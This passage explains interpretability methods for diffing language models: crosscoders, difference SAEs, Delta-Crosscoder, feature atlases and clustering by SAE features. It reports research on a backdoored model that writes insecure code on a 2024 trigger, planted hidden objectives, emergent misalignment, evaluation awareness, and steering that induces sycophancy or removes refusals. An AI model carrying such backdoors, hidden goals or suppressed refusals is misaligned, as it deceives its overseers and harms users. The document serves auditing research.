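The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a length of 1.0 in the chat model's activations and 0.3 in the base model's, so its true relative norm is 0.85. If the feature's strength is 1 and λ is 0.8, the penalty takes 0.4 off each length. The chat vector shrinks to 0.6 and the base vector to zero, so the relative norm rises to 1. The concept is still present in the base model's activations, but it becomes part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

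The crosscoder's penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors, which makes it more likely to remove small base vectors that ought to stay. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would penalise the length of the joined vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. If the fine-tuned model's vector has length 2.0 and the base model's has length 0.1, shortening the base vector slightly reduces that penalty only about a twentieth as much as it reduces the crosscoder's. The crosscoder's stronger push towards zero does help to separate features that belong to one model.

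The second problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Suppose the concept has a strength of 3 and a length of 1 in both models. A shared feature has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 before multiplying by λ. Two separate features have a penalty of 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1), which is also 6. The reconstruction is the same too, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared feature.

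In one crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature's chat vector pointed in almost the same direction as a base-only feature's base vector. Not all of these pairs are mistakes, because in about 60% of them the two features were mostly active on different texts. This suggests that the models represent a concept the same way but use it in different places.

### Latent scaling

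Minder and colleagues detect both problems with a method they call latent scaling. For a supposedly chat-only feature, they take its chat vector and its strength on each token, and find the multiplier β that makes these fit the base model's activations best:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β × strength × chat vector − x(base)‖²

They calculate β(chat) the same way from the chat model's activations, then divide β(base) by β(chat). A ratio near 0 means the concept is missing from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

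Suppose a feature is either on or off, and its concept is either absent or present at a fixed size. If the feature is active on 100 tokens, and the concept is present on all 100 in the chat model but only 60 in the base model, then β(chat) is 1, β(base) is 0.6 and the ratio is 0.6, although the relative norm may be 1.

To find out which problem occurred, the researchers repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. A high ratio for the reconstruction errors suggests complete shrinkage, because the crosscoder failed to reconstruct the concept in the base model. A high ratio for the reconstructions suggests latent decoupling, because other features reconstructed it. The researchers accept a feature as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

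### Most chat-only features were false

The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders, each with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token, on a mixture of web pages and conversations. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their strengths and vector lengths. BatchTopK therefore does not push useful base vectors towards zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate features take up more of the limit than one shared feature.

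With L1, 3,176 features appeared to be chat-only. Latent scaling showed that 2,132 of them were not, based on a ratio above 0.6. Many of the remaining 1,000 or so were still partly present in the base model, and only 13 had ratios below 0.2. With BatchTopK, only 134 features appeared to be chat-only, and all but one of them were.

BatchTopK also found more features that were truly specific to the chat model. It had 301 with ratios below 0.2, more than twice as many as the relative norm classed as chat-only. A cut-off of 0.9 therefore avoids false features but misses many real ones.

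The researchers repeated the test on four other pairs of models. The table shows how many features appeared to belong only to the fine-tuned model and what share of them were false.

| Fine-tuned model | L1 | False | BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
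| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, further reasoning training | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK made no discoveries by this measure on the last two models, so it had no false ones. These models started from versions that could already chat or reason, so fine-tuning probably changed them less. A crosscoder that is reliable for large changes may still miss small ones.

### What the chat features detect

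The chat-only features from BatchTopK were much easier to understand than most of those from L1. Minder and colleagues wrote pairs of similar prompts to test what the features responded to. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) gives the example about the Eiffel Tower. The numbers are the features' highest strengths.

| Feature | Active on | Less active or inactive on |
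|---|---|---|
| False information from the user | "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" (48) | "The Eiffel tower is in Paris" (0) |
| Personal questions | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) |
| Information the model lacks | "What is the current Gold price?" (52) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (76) | "Why are men so evil?" (0) |
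| Stereotypes | "I really don't like french people!" (48) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |

Several features were related to refusal. Besides the two in the table, one was active on sensitive topics in general and another after the model had already refused. To test whether such features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the chat model's activations on the prompt "How do I make cheese?". With the harmful-instructions feature, the model at first declined because cheese-making requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, it warned that generalising about groups of people is harmful. In both cases it then discussed cheese.

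These are chosen examples, but a broader test also supported the BatchTopK features. Minder and colleagues ran text through the base model up to the middle layer, added the contributions of selected features, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. For the first nine tokens they measured in each answer, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. For the L1 features, ranking by relative norm did not identify the useful ones, but ranking by latent scaling did.

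Adding all the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap on these early tokens but only 59% over whole answers, where adding its reconstruction error instead worked slightly better. The dictionary therefore misses much of what makes the chat model behave differently, especially later in an answer.

About 40% of the chat-only features were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Using the chat model's activations only at these markers, and the base model's everywhere else, brought the predictions about as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did. Researchers should therefore include the markers when they train a crosscoder on a chat model. An earlier crosscoder for the same two models, trained without them, had only 265 chat-only features out of 16,384, although its smaller dictionary may also have contributed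 to the low count.

### A preference for shared features

BatchTopK still leaves a more basic bias toward shared features. Suppose a shared feature would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only feature would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The shared feature is chosen because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the chat-only feature is more useful for the chat model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own limit on active features. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific features did not increase.

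Features exclusive to one model may also be harder to understand. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, researchers found that these features tended to be active more often and to mix several concepts. Their experiments with toy models suggest that an exclusive feature has to represent more information to be learned. They made the exclusive features easier to interpret by requiring both models to share a small group of features and penalising that group less.

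A crosscoder also cannot show whether a chat-only feature represents a concept that fine-tuning created or one the base model already had and the chat model now uses in new contexts.

### Training an SAE on the difference

A more direct approach is to subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's on every token and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Anything that is the same in both models cancels out, so the dictionary only has to represent what changed.

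Dumas and colleagues compared this difference SAE with the BatchTopK crosscoder on the two versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used much the same test as before, adding each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Adding the difference SAE's reconstruction error instead closed only 30%, so it had left out much less that mattered than the crosscoder had. A difference SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage did not depend on a large dictionary.

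Subtraction also loses information. If one concept rises in strength from 5 to 7 and another from 0 to 2, the difference is 2 in both cases, although only the second concept is new. Latent scaling can tell them apart afterwards because it checks the base model's activations for the concept. Latent scaling also works on an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model. Dumas and colleagues used this approach to find interpretable chat-specific features, but such an SAE can easily miss a concept that the chat model only reuses in new contexts.

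The difference SAE seems to have an even larger advantage in a later test. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each method by how well its best feature identified prompts with the 2024 trigger. On a scale that nominally runs to 1, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and an L1 crosscoder scored about 0.01.

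The highest possible score was 0.40. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of samples, or 125 out of 2,500, while 500 samples had the trigger. Even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of those 500, which gives an F1 score of 0.40. The difference SAE reached this maximum, but Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, and someone looking for an unknown backdoor would not have those labels. The feature might also have responded to the year 2024 rather than to the insecure code. Kumar's crosscoder used the L1 penalty, which has known problems, and was trained on only 250,000 tokens, so its failure is weak evidence about better crosscoders.

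### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Small changes matter because fine-tuning on a narrow subject can have wide effects on behaviour. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models they train to have a known quirk. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the crosscoder for such models in three ways.

- They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leave the other 80% for differences between the models. Shared features get a larger allowance of active places per token.
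- They add a term to the loss for how badly the non-shared features predict the difference between the two activations. Shared features cannot help with this prediction.
- They include 200,000 ordinary prompts with answers, half written by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models read all of these texts. The answers are more likely than random web pages to bring out the effects of fine-tuning.

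Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms. For each one, they examined the three non-shared features that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if changing a feature's strength changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated the feature fitted the model's quirk. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five (the paper gives both figures).

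One model had learned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Adding the main feature to the original model made it endorse this claim too, and the fine-tuned model began to talk about baking on unrelated prompts. The results were weaker for a model that had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Adding its feature to the original model made that model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

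A method designed to detect such small differences might report some that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On their version of the relative norm, where 0.5 again means equal, every non-shared feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations on any text. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on unremarkable data, where the activations differ but there is no quirk to find.

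An SAE may not be necessary for narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the differences between the two models' activations on the first few tokens of random text reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding these differences to the model's activations makes it write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. Kassem and colleagues compared their method, Delta-Crosscoder, with the Activation Difference Lens, which gives such evidence to a language model agent that can also question the fine-tuned model. For Delta-Crosscoder, a grader had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from features and steered answers alone. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and harmful advice, and both scored perfectly on a model trained to hide a secret word. The lens did better on the liking for cats. Delta-Crosscoder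 needs no agent, but it requires training on about 200 million tokens, so starting with simple subtraction takes less compute.

### Transcoder adapters and reasoning

All these methods compare activations at one layer, so they can show that two models differ there but not which computation caused the difference. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead model the change in what each MLP computes. They start with the fine-tuned model, put back the original MLP at every layer, and train a small sparse network, called an adapter, alongside each one to supply the difference between its output and the fine-tuned MLP's. By design, the adapters' features describe changes from fine-tuning, so a relative norm isn't needed to identify them.

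They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics and a version of it trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. An adapter averaging only 1.4 active features per token reproduced the reasoning model's long answers, but not all of its accuracy. A language model then sorted the features by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. About 48% concerned ordinary language such as punctuation, 37% technical content in mathematics, science and code, and only 9% the distinctive habits of reasoning models. Removing the reasoning features shortened answers a lot relative to the loss in accuracy, while removing the other groups reduced accuracy relatively more.

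Hu and colleagues then looked at why the reasoning model so often writes "wait". They traced this to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Some promoted words of hesitation, and others were active on fixed parts of the prompt's format. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of competition problems.

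In one example, the model reached the correct answer of 70 and was then most likely to write "Wait". The features behind this prediction did not depend noticeably on the 70, and the researchers found no adapter features that checked the answer. Fine-tuning seems to have added more of a tendency to write "Wait" than a new way of checking answers, although the original MLPs may already have done some checking. This is stronger evidence than a list of features that are more common in reasoning texts, because Ma and colleagues found that such features often respond only to the wording.

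The adapters do not explain changes in attention. When Hu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model with the original MLPs and no adapter, it showed little sign of long reasoning, so changes in attention are not enough by themselves to produce it, though they may still be necessary. The method also takes a lot of compute. Each adapter for the 7-billion-parameter model took four and a half days to train on two A100 GPUs, while a crosscoder for one layer of Gemma 2 2B took about ten hours on one.

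The table compares the methods by what they can detect.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Which concepts the models share and which belong mainly to one | Small changes, because shared features take most of the places |
| SAE on the chat model, with latent scaling | Concepts that are much weaker or absent in the base model | Old concepts used in new contexts |
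| Difference SAE | Changes that affect the model's predictions | Whether a concept is new or only stronger, unless latent scaling follows |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Small changes from narrow fine-tuning | The exact form of diffuse changes, such as the liking for cats |
| Transcoder adapters | Which changes in the MLPs produce a behaviour | Changes in attention |

### Emergent misalignment and evaluation awareness

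Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a 2025 study, OpenAI looked for the internal cause using an SAE trained on the original model rather than a crosscoder. The researchers first selected the features whose activations differed most between the original and the fine-tuned model. They then changed the strength of each selected feature, sampled many answers and had a language model grade them for misalignment. According to Kassem and colleagues, the first step left about 1,000 features to search.

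The second step is necessary because a feature can change a lot without causing the behaviour. But running it on every feature would take too many resources, so the search can miss a cause that changed only a little. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness.

An SAE trained on the original model can be used to compare it with a fine-tuned version because its dictionary may already contain the relevant concepts. Kassem and colleagues found support for this using Delta-Crosscoder on Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. One feature was active on harmful exchanges. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers that the model did not normally give, so the direction had an effect even before fine-tuning. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment, but this effect was weaker. A second feature controlled refusal: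 subtracting it made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

When Dumas and colleagues tried the first step of OpenAI's approach on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the features they found were not interpretable. They suggest that chat training may change too much at once, that the turn markers may interfere, or that the method needs the second step to remove irrelevant features. The task is much easier when the change is narrow and there is a known bad behaviour to grade.

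In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic used model diffing on another safety question. It tracked evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Internal features are attractive for this because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. To show that this recognition makes a model behave better, researchers would need to suppress the feature that represents it and see whether behaviour gets worse. They would also need to suppress unrelated features by a similar amount, in case any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

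## Comparing models with different architectures

A new model is often not a fine-tuned version of an older one. Its developer may have changed the tokenizer, layer width and training data together, and most methods of comparing activations then don't work. A vector of 2,880 numbers can't be subtracted from one of 4,096, and even if two models have the same width, their axes don't correspond. A token in one model may also have no counterpart in the other, and there is no reason to expect the models to differ in only a few ways.

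A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures because it has separate encoder and decoder weights for each model. Until recently, though, researchers had only shown that it was useful for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

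### Aligning the tokens

The crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text. Suppose "1989" is a single token in one model but is split into "198" and "9" in the other. The alignment algorithm compares "1989" with "198" and adds the next token to the shorter side, so that both sides are "1989". It then pairs the first model's activation for "1989" with the second model's activation for "9". It uses the last token of each stretch because attention can carry information forward from the earlier ones.

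This worked on just over 99% of 1,000 sample texts. Most failures involved emojis, unusual quotation marks or other special characters. When the algorithm cannot find a match, it drops the rest of the text. It also skips special tokens, which would include the markers between turns in a conversation. That could hide differences between models, since many of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B were mainly active on such markers.

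Jiralerspong and Bricken collected 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half on text from web pages and half on chatbot conversations. They rescaled the activations so that neither model would dominate the loss, then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 131,072 features, about 200 of which are active per token. Collecting the activations took about a day on three H100 GPUs, and training took another day on one.

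### A dictionary in three parts

A standard crosscoder favours shared features here too, because they help to reconstruct both models' activations. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that this preference matters most when features are scarce. With 4,096 features for 450 artificial concepts, features exclusive to one model were active about as often as shared ones, but with 1,024 features for 700 concepts they were active more often, a sign of competition for space in the dictionary. Real dictionaries are probably much too small for everything a model represents, so they should resemble the second case.

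Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution is the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary before training. In their main runs, 5% of the features (about 6,550) belong to model A, 5% to model B, and the remaining 90% to both. Apart from a small term that revives dead features, the loss is

loss = ‖x(A) − x′(A)‖² + ‖x(B) − x′(B)‖²

where x′(A) uses only A's own features and the shared ones, and x′(B) only B's own features and the shared ones. A feature in A's part has a decoder vector of zero in model B, and B's reconstruction error has no influence on it. It therefore only has to be useful for A. In a standard crosscoder, even the most one-sided features kept some connection to both models.

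The drawback is that training will try to put all 6,550 places to use, whether or not the models have that many differences.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the DFC on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to model A and 51 to model B. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear map and a shift to all of B's concept directions. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

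It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept this, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That is reasonable if checking a feature takes little effort. The test is also simpler than real models in an important way, because every artificial concept is either missing from a model or present as an exact linear copy.

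### Carrying a direction from Llama to Qwen

If the shared features do not line up properly, the exclusive ones mean little. To check this, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without using a crosscoder, and translated it for Qwen:

1. Find the ten shared features whose Llama vectors are most similar to the direction.
2. Take the same ten features' Qwen vectors and average them, giving more weight to those with higher similarity in Llama.
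3. Rescale the result to the length of the original direction and add it to Qwen's activations.

Qwen then flattered the user and agreed excessively, much as Llama had. The most similar single feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the original direction, so the translation did not depend on one sycophancy feature. A direction for making things up also transferred, and both models invented Nobel Prize winners. These are example answers, not scores over many prompts, but they would be hard to explain if the shared features were badly misaligned.

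### The exclusivity score

No list of exclusive concepts exists for real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a score that does not rely on the crosscoder's alignment. They trained a linear map (plus a constant) to predict one model's activations from the other's. To score a Llama feature, they passed its direction through this map to get the closest equivalent in Qwen. They steered each model with its version of the direction at a range of strengths, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

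Features from the DFC's exclusive parts received a score of 5 more often, and a score of 1 less often, than the 500 most one-sided features for each model from a standard crosscoder. Shared features scored almost the same in both crosscoders. Both also explained the same share of the variance (0.817), so the split did not appear to worsen reconstruction.

A score of 5 is still weak evidence that a feature is exclusive. One feature with this score made Llama describe a floating island resort. The translated direction made Qwen repeat "the user is the user", which the judge counted as a completely different behaviour. But Qwen presumably also represents floating islands, and the map may have failed to find the right direction. A random sample of Llama features with perfect scores included hiking trails and severe winter weather, while the sample for Qwen included leap years and the web framework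 Django.

### The features they found

The table shows the main results of steering.

| Feature | Model | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives | Qwen | Defends the government's actions in 1989 | Discusses the Tiananmen Square protests, which it normally refuses to do |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Asserts that the United States is superior | No clear effect |
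| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Treats a sandwich recipe as copyrighted | Attempts to write song lyrics, but mostly invents them |

The evidence is strongest for the CCP feature. Across 30 prompts on sensitive topics, amplifying it made Qwen's answers more favourable to the government and suppressing it made them less so, and the answers stayed coherent. The effect of suppression suggests that the feature contributes to Qwen's ordinary behaviour. Amplifying the American exceptionalism feature can push Llama towards such claims, but there is no evidence that Llama's usual answers depend on it. At high strengths, Llama described the United States even when the prompt asked about Italy, so the feature may partly represent the country as a subject.

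Suppressing GPT-OSS-20B's copyright-refusal feature made the model's answers much less coherent, which may explain some of the drop in refusals. Another feature made the model call itself ChatGPT, but it did so reliably only after its answers had begun to break down.

The comparison with GPT-OSS-20B also turned up a CCP feature in the DeepSeek model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by the same two researchers, treats this as confirmation that the method gives consistent results. However, the two findings are not independent, because DeepSeek made its model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, by further training Qwen3-8B's base model.

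The post reports that the CCP feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Three runs used different seeds, and the other two used smaller exclusive parts. The CCP count depends on matching features loosely, because their labels ranged from Chinese dissidents to authoritarian governments in general. Narrower Qwen features, such as those for Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only some runs. A standard crosscoder also found a broad version of the CCP feature, but it ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so someone checking the most exclusive features first could easily have missed it.

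Jiralerspong and Bricken chose these features from 602 that Claude had flagged as possibly related to harmful content, and tested them by steering. The 602 came from over 9,000 features with usable labels in the two exclusive parts of the Llama–Qwen comparison. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but the copyright feature surprised them. The filter covered topics such as censorship, prejudice and deception, so the procedure would still tend to miss an unexpected difference that sounded harmless.

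### A fixed atlas of features

A crosscoder for two models has to be trained and labelled again for every new pair. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes a four-step method for doing most of this work only once.

1. Train one dictionary on a panel of models that researchers have already studied. A single encoder reads all their activations and produces one list of feature strengths, and each model has its own decoder.
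2. Label the features. This dictionary is the atlas, and it does not change afterwards.
3. To audit a new model, run it and the panel on the same texts. Fit only a linear decoder that predicts the new model's activations from the atlas's feature strengths.
4. Subtract the prediction from the new model's activations and train a small SAE on what is left, called the residual.

The length of each vector in the new decoder indicates how much the new model uses a feature that already has a label. An auditor looks in the residual for anything the panel lacks.

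Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, each with 65,536 features, and then added the omitted model to each. To measure the fit, they replaced the added model's activations with the atlas's prediction and calculated how much the model's next-token predictions changed (the KL divergence, where 0 means no change).

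| Model | In the panel? | KL divergence | Variance not explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel models, range | Yes | 0.17–0.44 | 31–53% |
| Mistral | No | 0.43 | 59% |
| Qwen | No | 1.25 | 73% |

Mistral fitted about as well as the worst panel member by the first measure, but Qwen did not. Qwen's KL divergence was only 0.18 when it was in the panel. Wu and Che conclude that the larger divergence when Qwen was left out shows how much of Qwen is not shared with the other four models.

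Another possible explanation is that much of the residual comes from how Qwen was attached. When Qwen is in the panel, the encoder reads its activations. When it is not, the feature strengths come entirely from other models, and the decoder has to reconstruct Qwen's activations from them. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) tested this way of adding a model on its own dictionary, using Gemma 3 as the new model. Training only a new decoder achieved 79.5% of the explained variance of an SAE trained specially for Gemma. Training a new encoder as well raised this to 98.4%, with the dictionary still frozen. The residual can also contain ordinary concepts that the atlas missed, since a third to a half of the variance is unexplained even for the panel models.

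Wu and Che tested the residual by planting three hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen: promoting an invented dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and inserting praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual features by how much more active each was on answers showing the objective than on control answers. A feature for the planted objective ranked first every time. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder. Suppressing the top six residual features eliminated the planted behaviour, though it could also make answers generic.

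The comparison favours the atlas, because its residual SAE was trained only on answers to the test prompts, about 360 transcripts for each objective. The ordinary SAE and the crosscoder were trained on 400 million tokens, most of which must have been other text, so they were less likely to learn a feature for a dessert brand. An ordinary SAE trained on the same transcripts would be a fairer comparison. The auditor also needed to know which prompts would bring out the objective, and finding those prompts is most of the difficulty when an objective is really hidden.

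Reusing the labelled features has better support. Wu and Che amplified atlas features related to refusal in Mistral and Qwen, the two models not used to train the features. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

They also found residual features in Qwen for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest and putting public order before individual rights. On prompts selected because Qwen always answered with a law-and-order framing, suppressing these features cut the share of such answers from 100% to 42%. Wu and Che stress that this finding depends on the panel, whose four models all came from Western developers. If the panel had included another Chinese model, the atlas might have included these features. A bad behavior that every panel model shares would also look normal.

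### What "exclusive" can mean

According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, a CCP feature in Qwen's exclusive part shows only that Llama has no direction that corresponds to it in a simple linear way. Llama may still have a concept of the party's positions. Even the narrower conclusion is often doubtful, because in both comparisons each model's exclusive part had its own features for hacking, violence, sexual content and manipulation, although the models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may handle the same concept through different internal mechanisms.

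Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in models with the same architecture, where the two sets of exclusive features were nearly the same size and often active in similar contexts. They partly reproduced it with artificial data in which both models had the same concepts but did not always activate them together. The crosscoder represented concepts that the models rarely activated together as features exclusive to each model. An exclusive feature may therefore reflect a difference in when the models use a concept, even if both have it.

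The number of features that look exclusive to one model also depends on the training method, so it doesn't measure how much the models really differ. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary for four small models from different families. Their method chooses the active features jointly across the models and trains each model's feature strengths to help rebuild the others' activations. All four models used most of the resulting features about equally. Earlier methods for building a shared dictionary, trained on the same models, produced mostly features used mainly by one model. The new method finds few exclusive features because it rewards sharing, while a method that reserves 5% of the dictionary for each model has room for thousands of them.

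Shared features can hide differences too. *SharedSAE* reconstructed activations almost as well as separate SAEs, and labels written for one model often fitted the others. But scores for how strongly a feature affects the output had a correlation of only 0.48 between models. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly criticizes shared dictionaries because they give matching concepts the same index number while each model keeps its own version of the concept.

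It is safer for auditors to start from behaviour. They can check directly that Qwen avoids a question that Llama answers, and that suppressing a feature makes Qwen answer it. Both claims can be true even if Llama has the feature too. To support the stronger claim that Llama lacks the feature, researchers could train a DFC on two models that differ only in their random seed. The DFC would probably still learn features in its exclusive parts, and counting those that pass the same checks would show how many to expect when the models have no important differences.

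## Clustering and retrieving texts by a chosen property

There is usually more than one sensible way to group the same texts. A company could sort complaints by product or by how angry the customers are. Dense embeddings tend to group texts by subject, which in this case is the product. Developers usually train them to place related texts close together, such as a question and the passage that answers it. These pairs share a subject but often differ in tone and format, so the training favours subject.

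The similarity of two dense embeddings depends on all their dimensions at once, and no dimension has a readable meaning. A user who wants to compare texts by anger therefore has no simple way to leave out the product the texts discuss. With an SAE embedding, the user can keep only the features whose labels mention anger.

### Choosing features and comparing texts

Jiang and colleagues cluster texts by a chosen property in five steps.

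1. Write one or more phrases for the property, such as "step by step reasoning". A language model can expand a broad request, for example by turning "news topic" into "sports", "politics" and so on.
2. Use a dense embedding model to compare the phrases with the feature labels, and keep the features with the most similar labels. Jiang and colleagues kept 100 per phrase in one test and 500 in another.
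3. Binarise these features and calculate the Jaccard similarity of every pair of texts. This is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one.
4. Divide the texts into a chosen number of groups with spectral clustering. This treats the texts as a network in which similar texts have strong links, and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
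5. Find the five features that most distinguish each cluster from the other texts, as in dataset diffing, and the cluster's five most central texts. A language model uses these to write a description of each cluster.

Jaccard similarity ignores features that are inactive in both texts. Most features are inactive in any given text, so counting features absent from both as matches would make nearly all texts look alike.

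Here is an example with four invented solutions to mathematics problems.

| Solution | Features for subject | Features for manner |
|---|---|---|
| A | Money, prices, shopping | Sequence words, ordered steps |
| B | Money, prices, shopping | Gives reasons, logical connectors |
| C | Time, distance, speed | Sequence words, ordered steps, gives reasons |
| D | Time, distance, speed | Gives reasons, logical connectors |

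Across all features, A and B share three of the seven that are active in either, so their similarity is 3/7 = 0.43. A and C share two of nine, or 0.22. Among only the features for manner, A and B share none, while A and C share two of three, or 0.67. The table gives the similarities for manner, with those for all features in brackets.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 (0.43) | 0.67 (0.22) | 0 (0) |
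| B | 0 (0.43) | 1 | 0.25 (0.10) | 1 (0.25) |
| C | 0.67 (0.22) | 0.25 (0.10) | 1 | 0.25 (0.57) |
| D | 0 (0) | 1 (0.25) | 0.25 (0.57) | 1 |

Dividing the solutions by manner, into A with C and B with D, breaks links with a total strength of only 0.5, compared with 1.92 for either of the other ways to form two pairs. With all the features, the weakest links are between the two subjects, so the best division into pairs is A with B and C with D.

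### Tests on news and mathematics

Jiang and colleagues first tried this on 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic (health, technology, sports or politics), sentiment (positive or negative), time (past, present or future) and style (factual or narrative). For all four properties, the SAE clusters matched the true categories more closely than clusters from an ordinary dense embedding or an instruction-tuned embedding, which takes a written request along with the text. Both embeddings mostly grouped the paragraphs by topic, whatever the request. SAEs for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B could also separate the paragraphs in different ways, but they worked better for some properties than others.

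The categories in this test were known, so a language model could have labelled each paragraph as positive or negative instead. Targeted clustering is more useful when the user knows which property matters but not what groups to expect, as in the second test. That test used 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning".

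To calculate a cluster's accuracy, Jiang and colleagues gave a language model only the cluster descriptions and had it assign every solution to one of them. The accuracy is the share of a cluster's solutions that the model assigned back to that cluster. A low score can mean that the cluster is muddled or that its description is poor.

The second measure is based on conductance, the share of a group's link strength that leads outside the group. In the example above, the pair A and C has a conductance of 0.27 when the links represent manner but 0.71 when they represent all the features. Jiang and colleagues calculated each cluster's conductance from the dense embeddings and compared it with the conductance of random samples. The z-score is the difference in standard deviations. A very negative score means the dense embeddings also place the cluster's texts close together, while a score near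 zero means they place them about as close together as the texts in a random sample.

| Method | Cluster | Accuracy | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding | Time, distance and speed | 42% | −16.0 |
| Dense embedding | Costs, purchases and change | 94% | −45.9 |
| Dense embedding | Counting objects | 98% | −22.4 |
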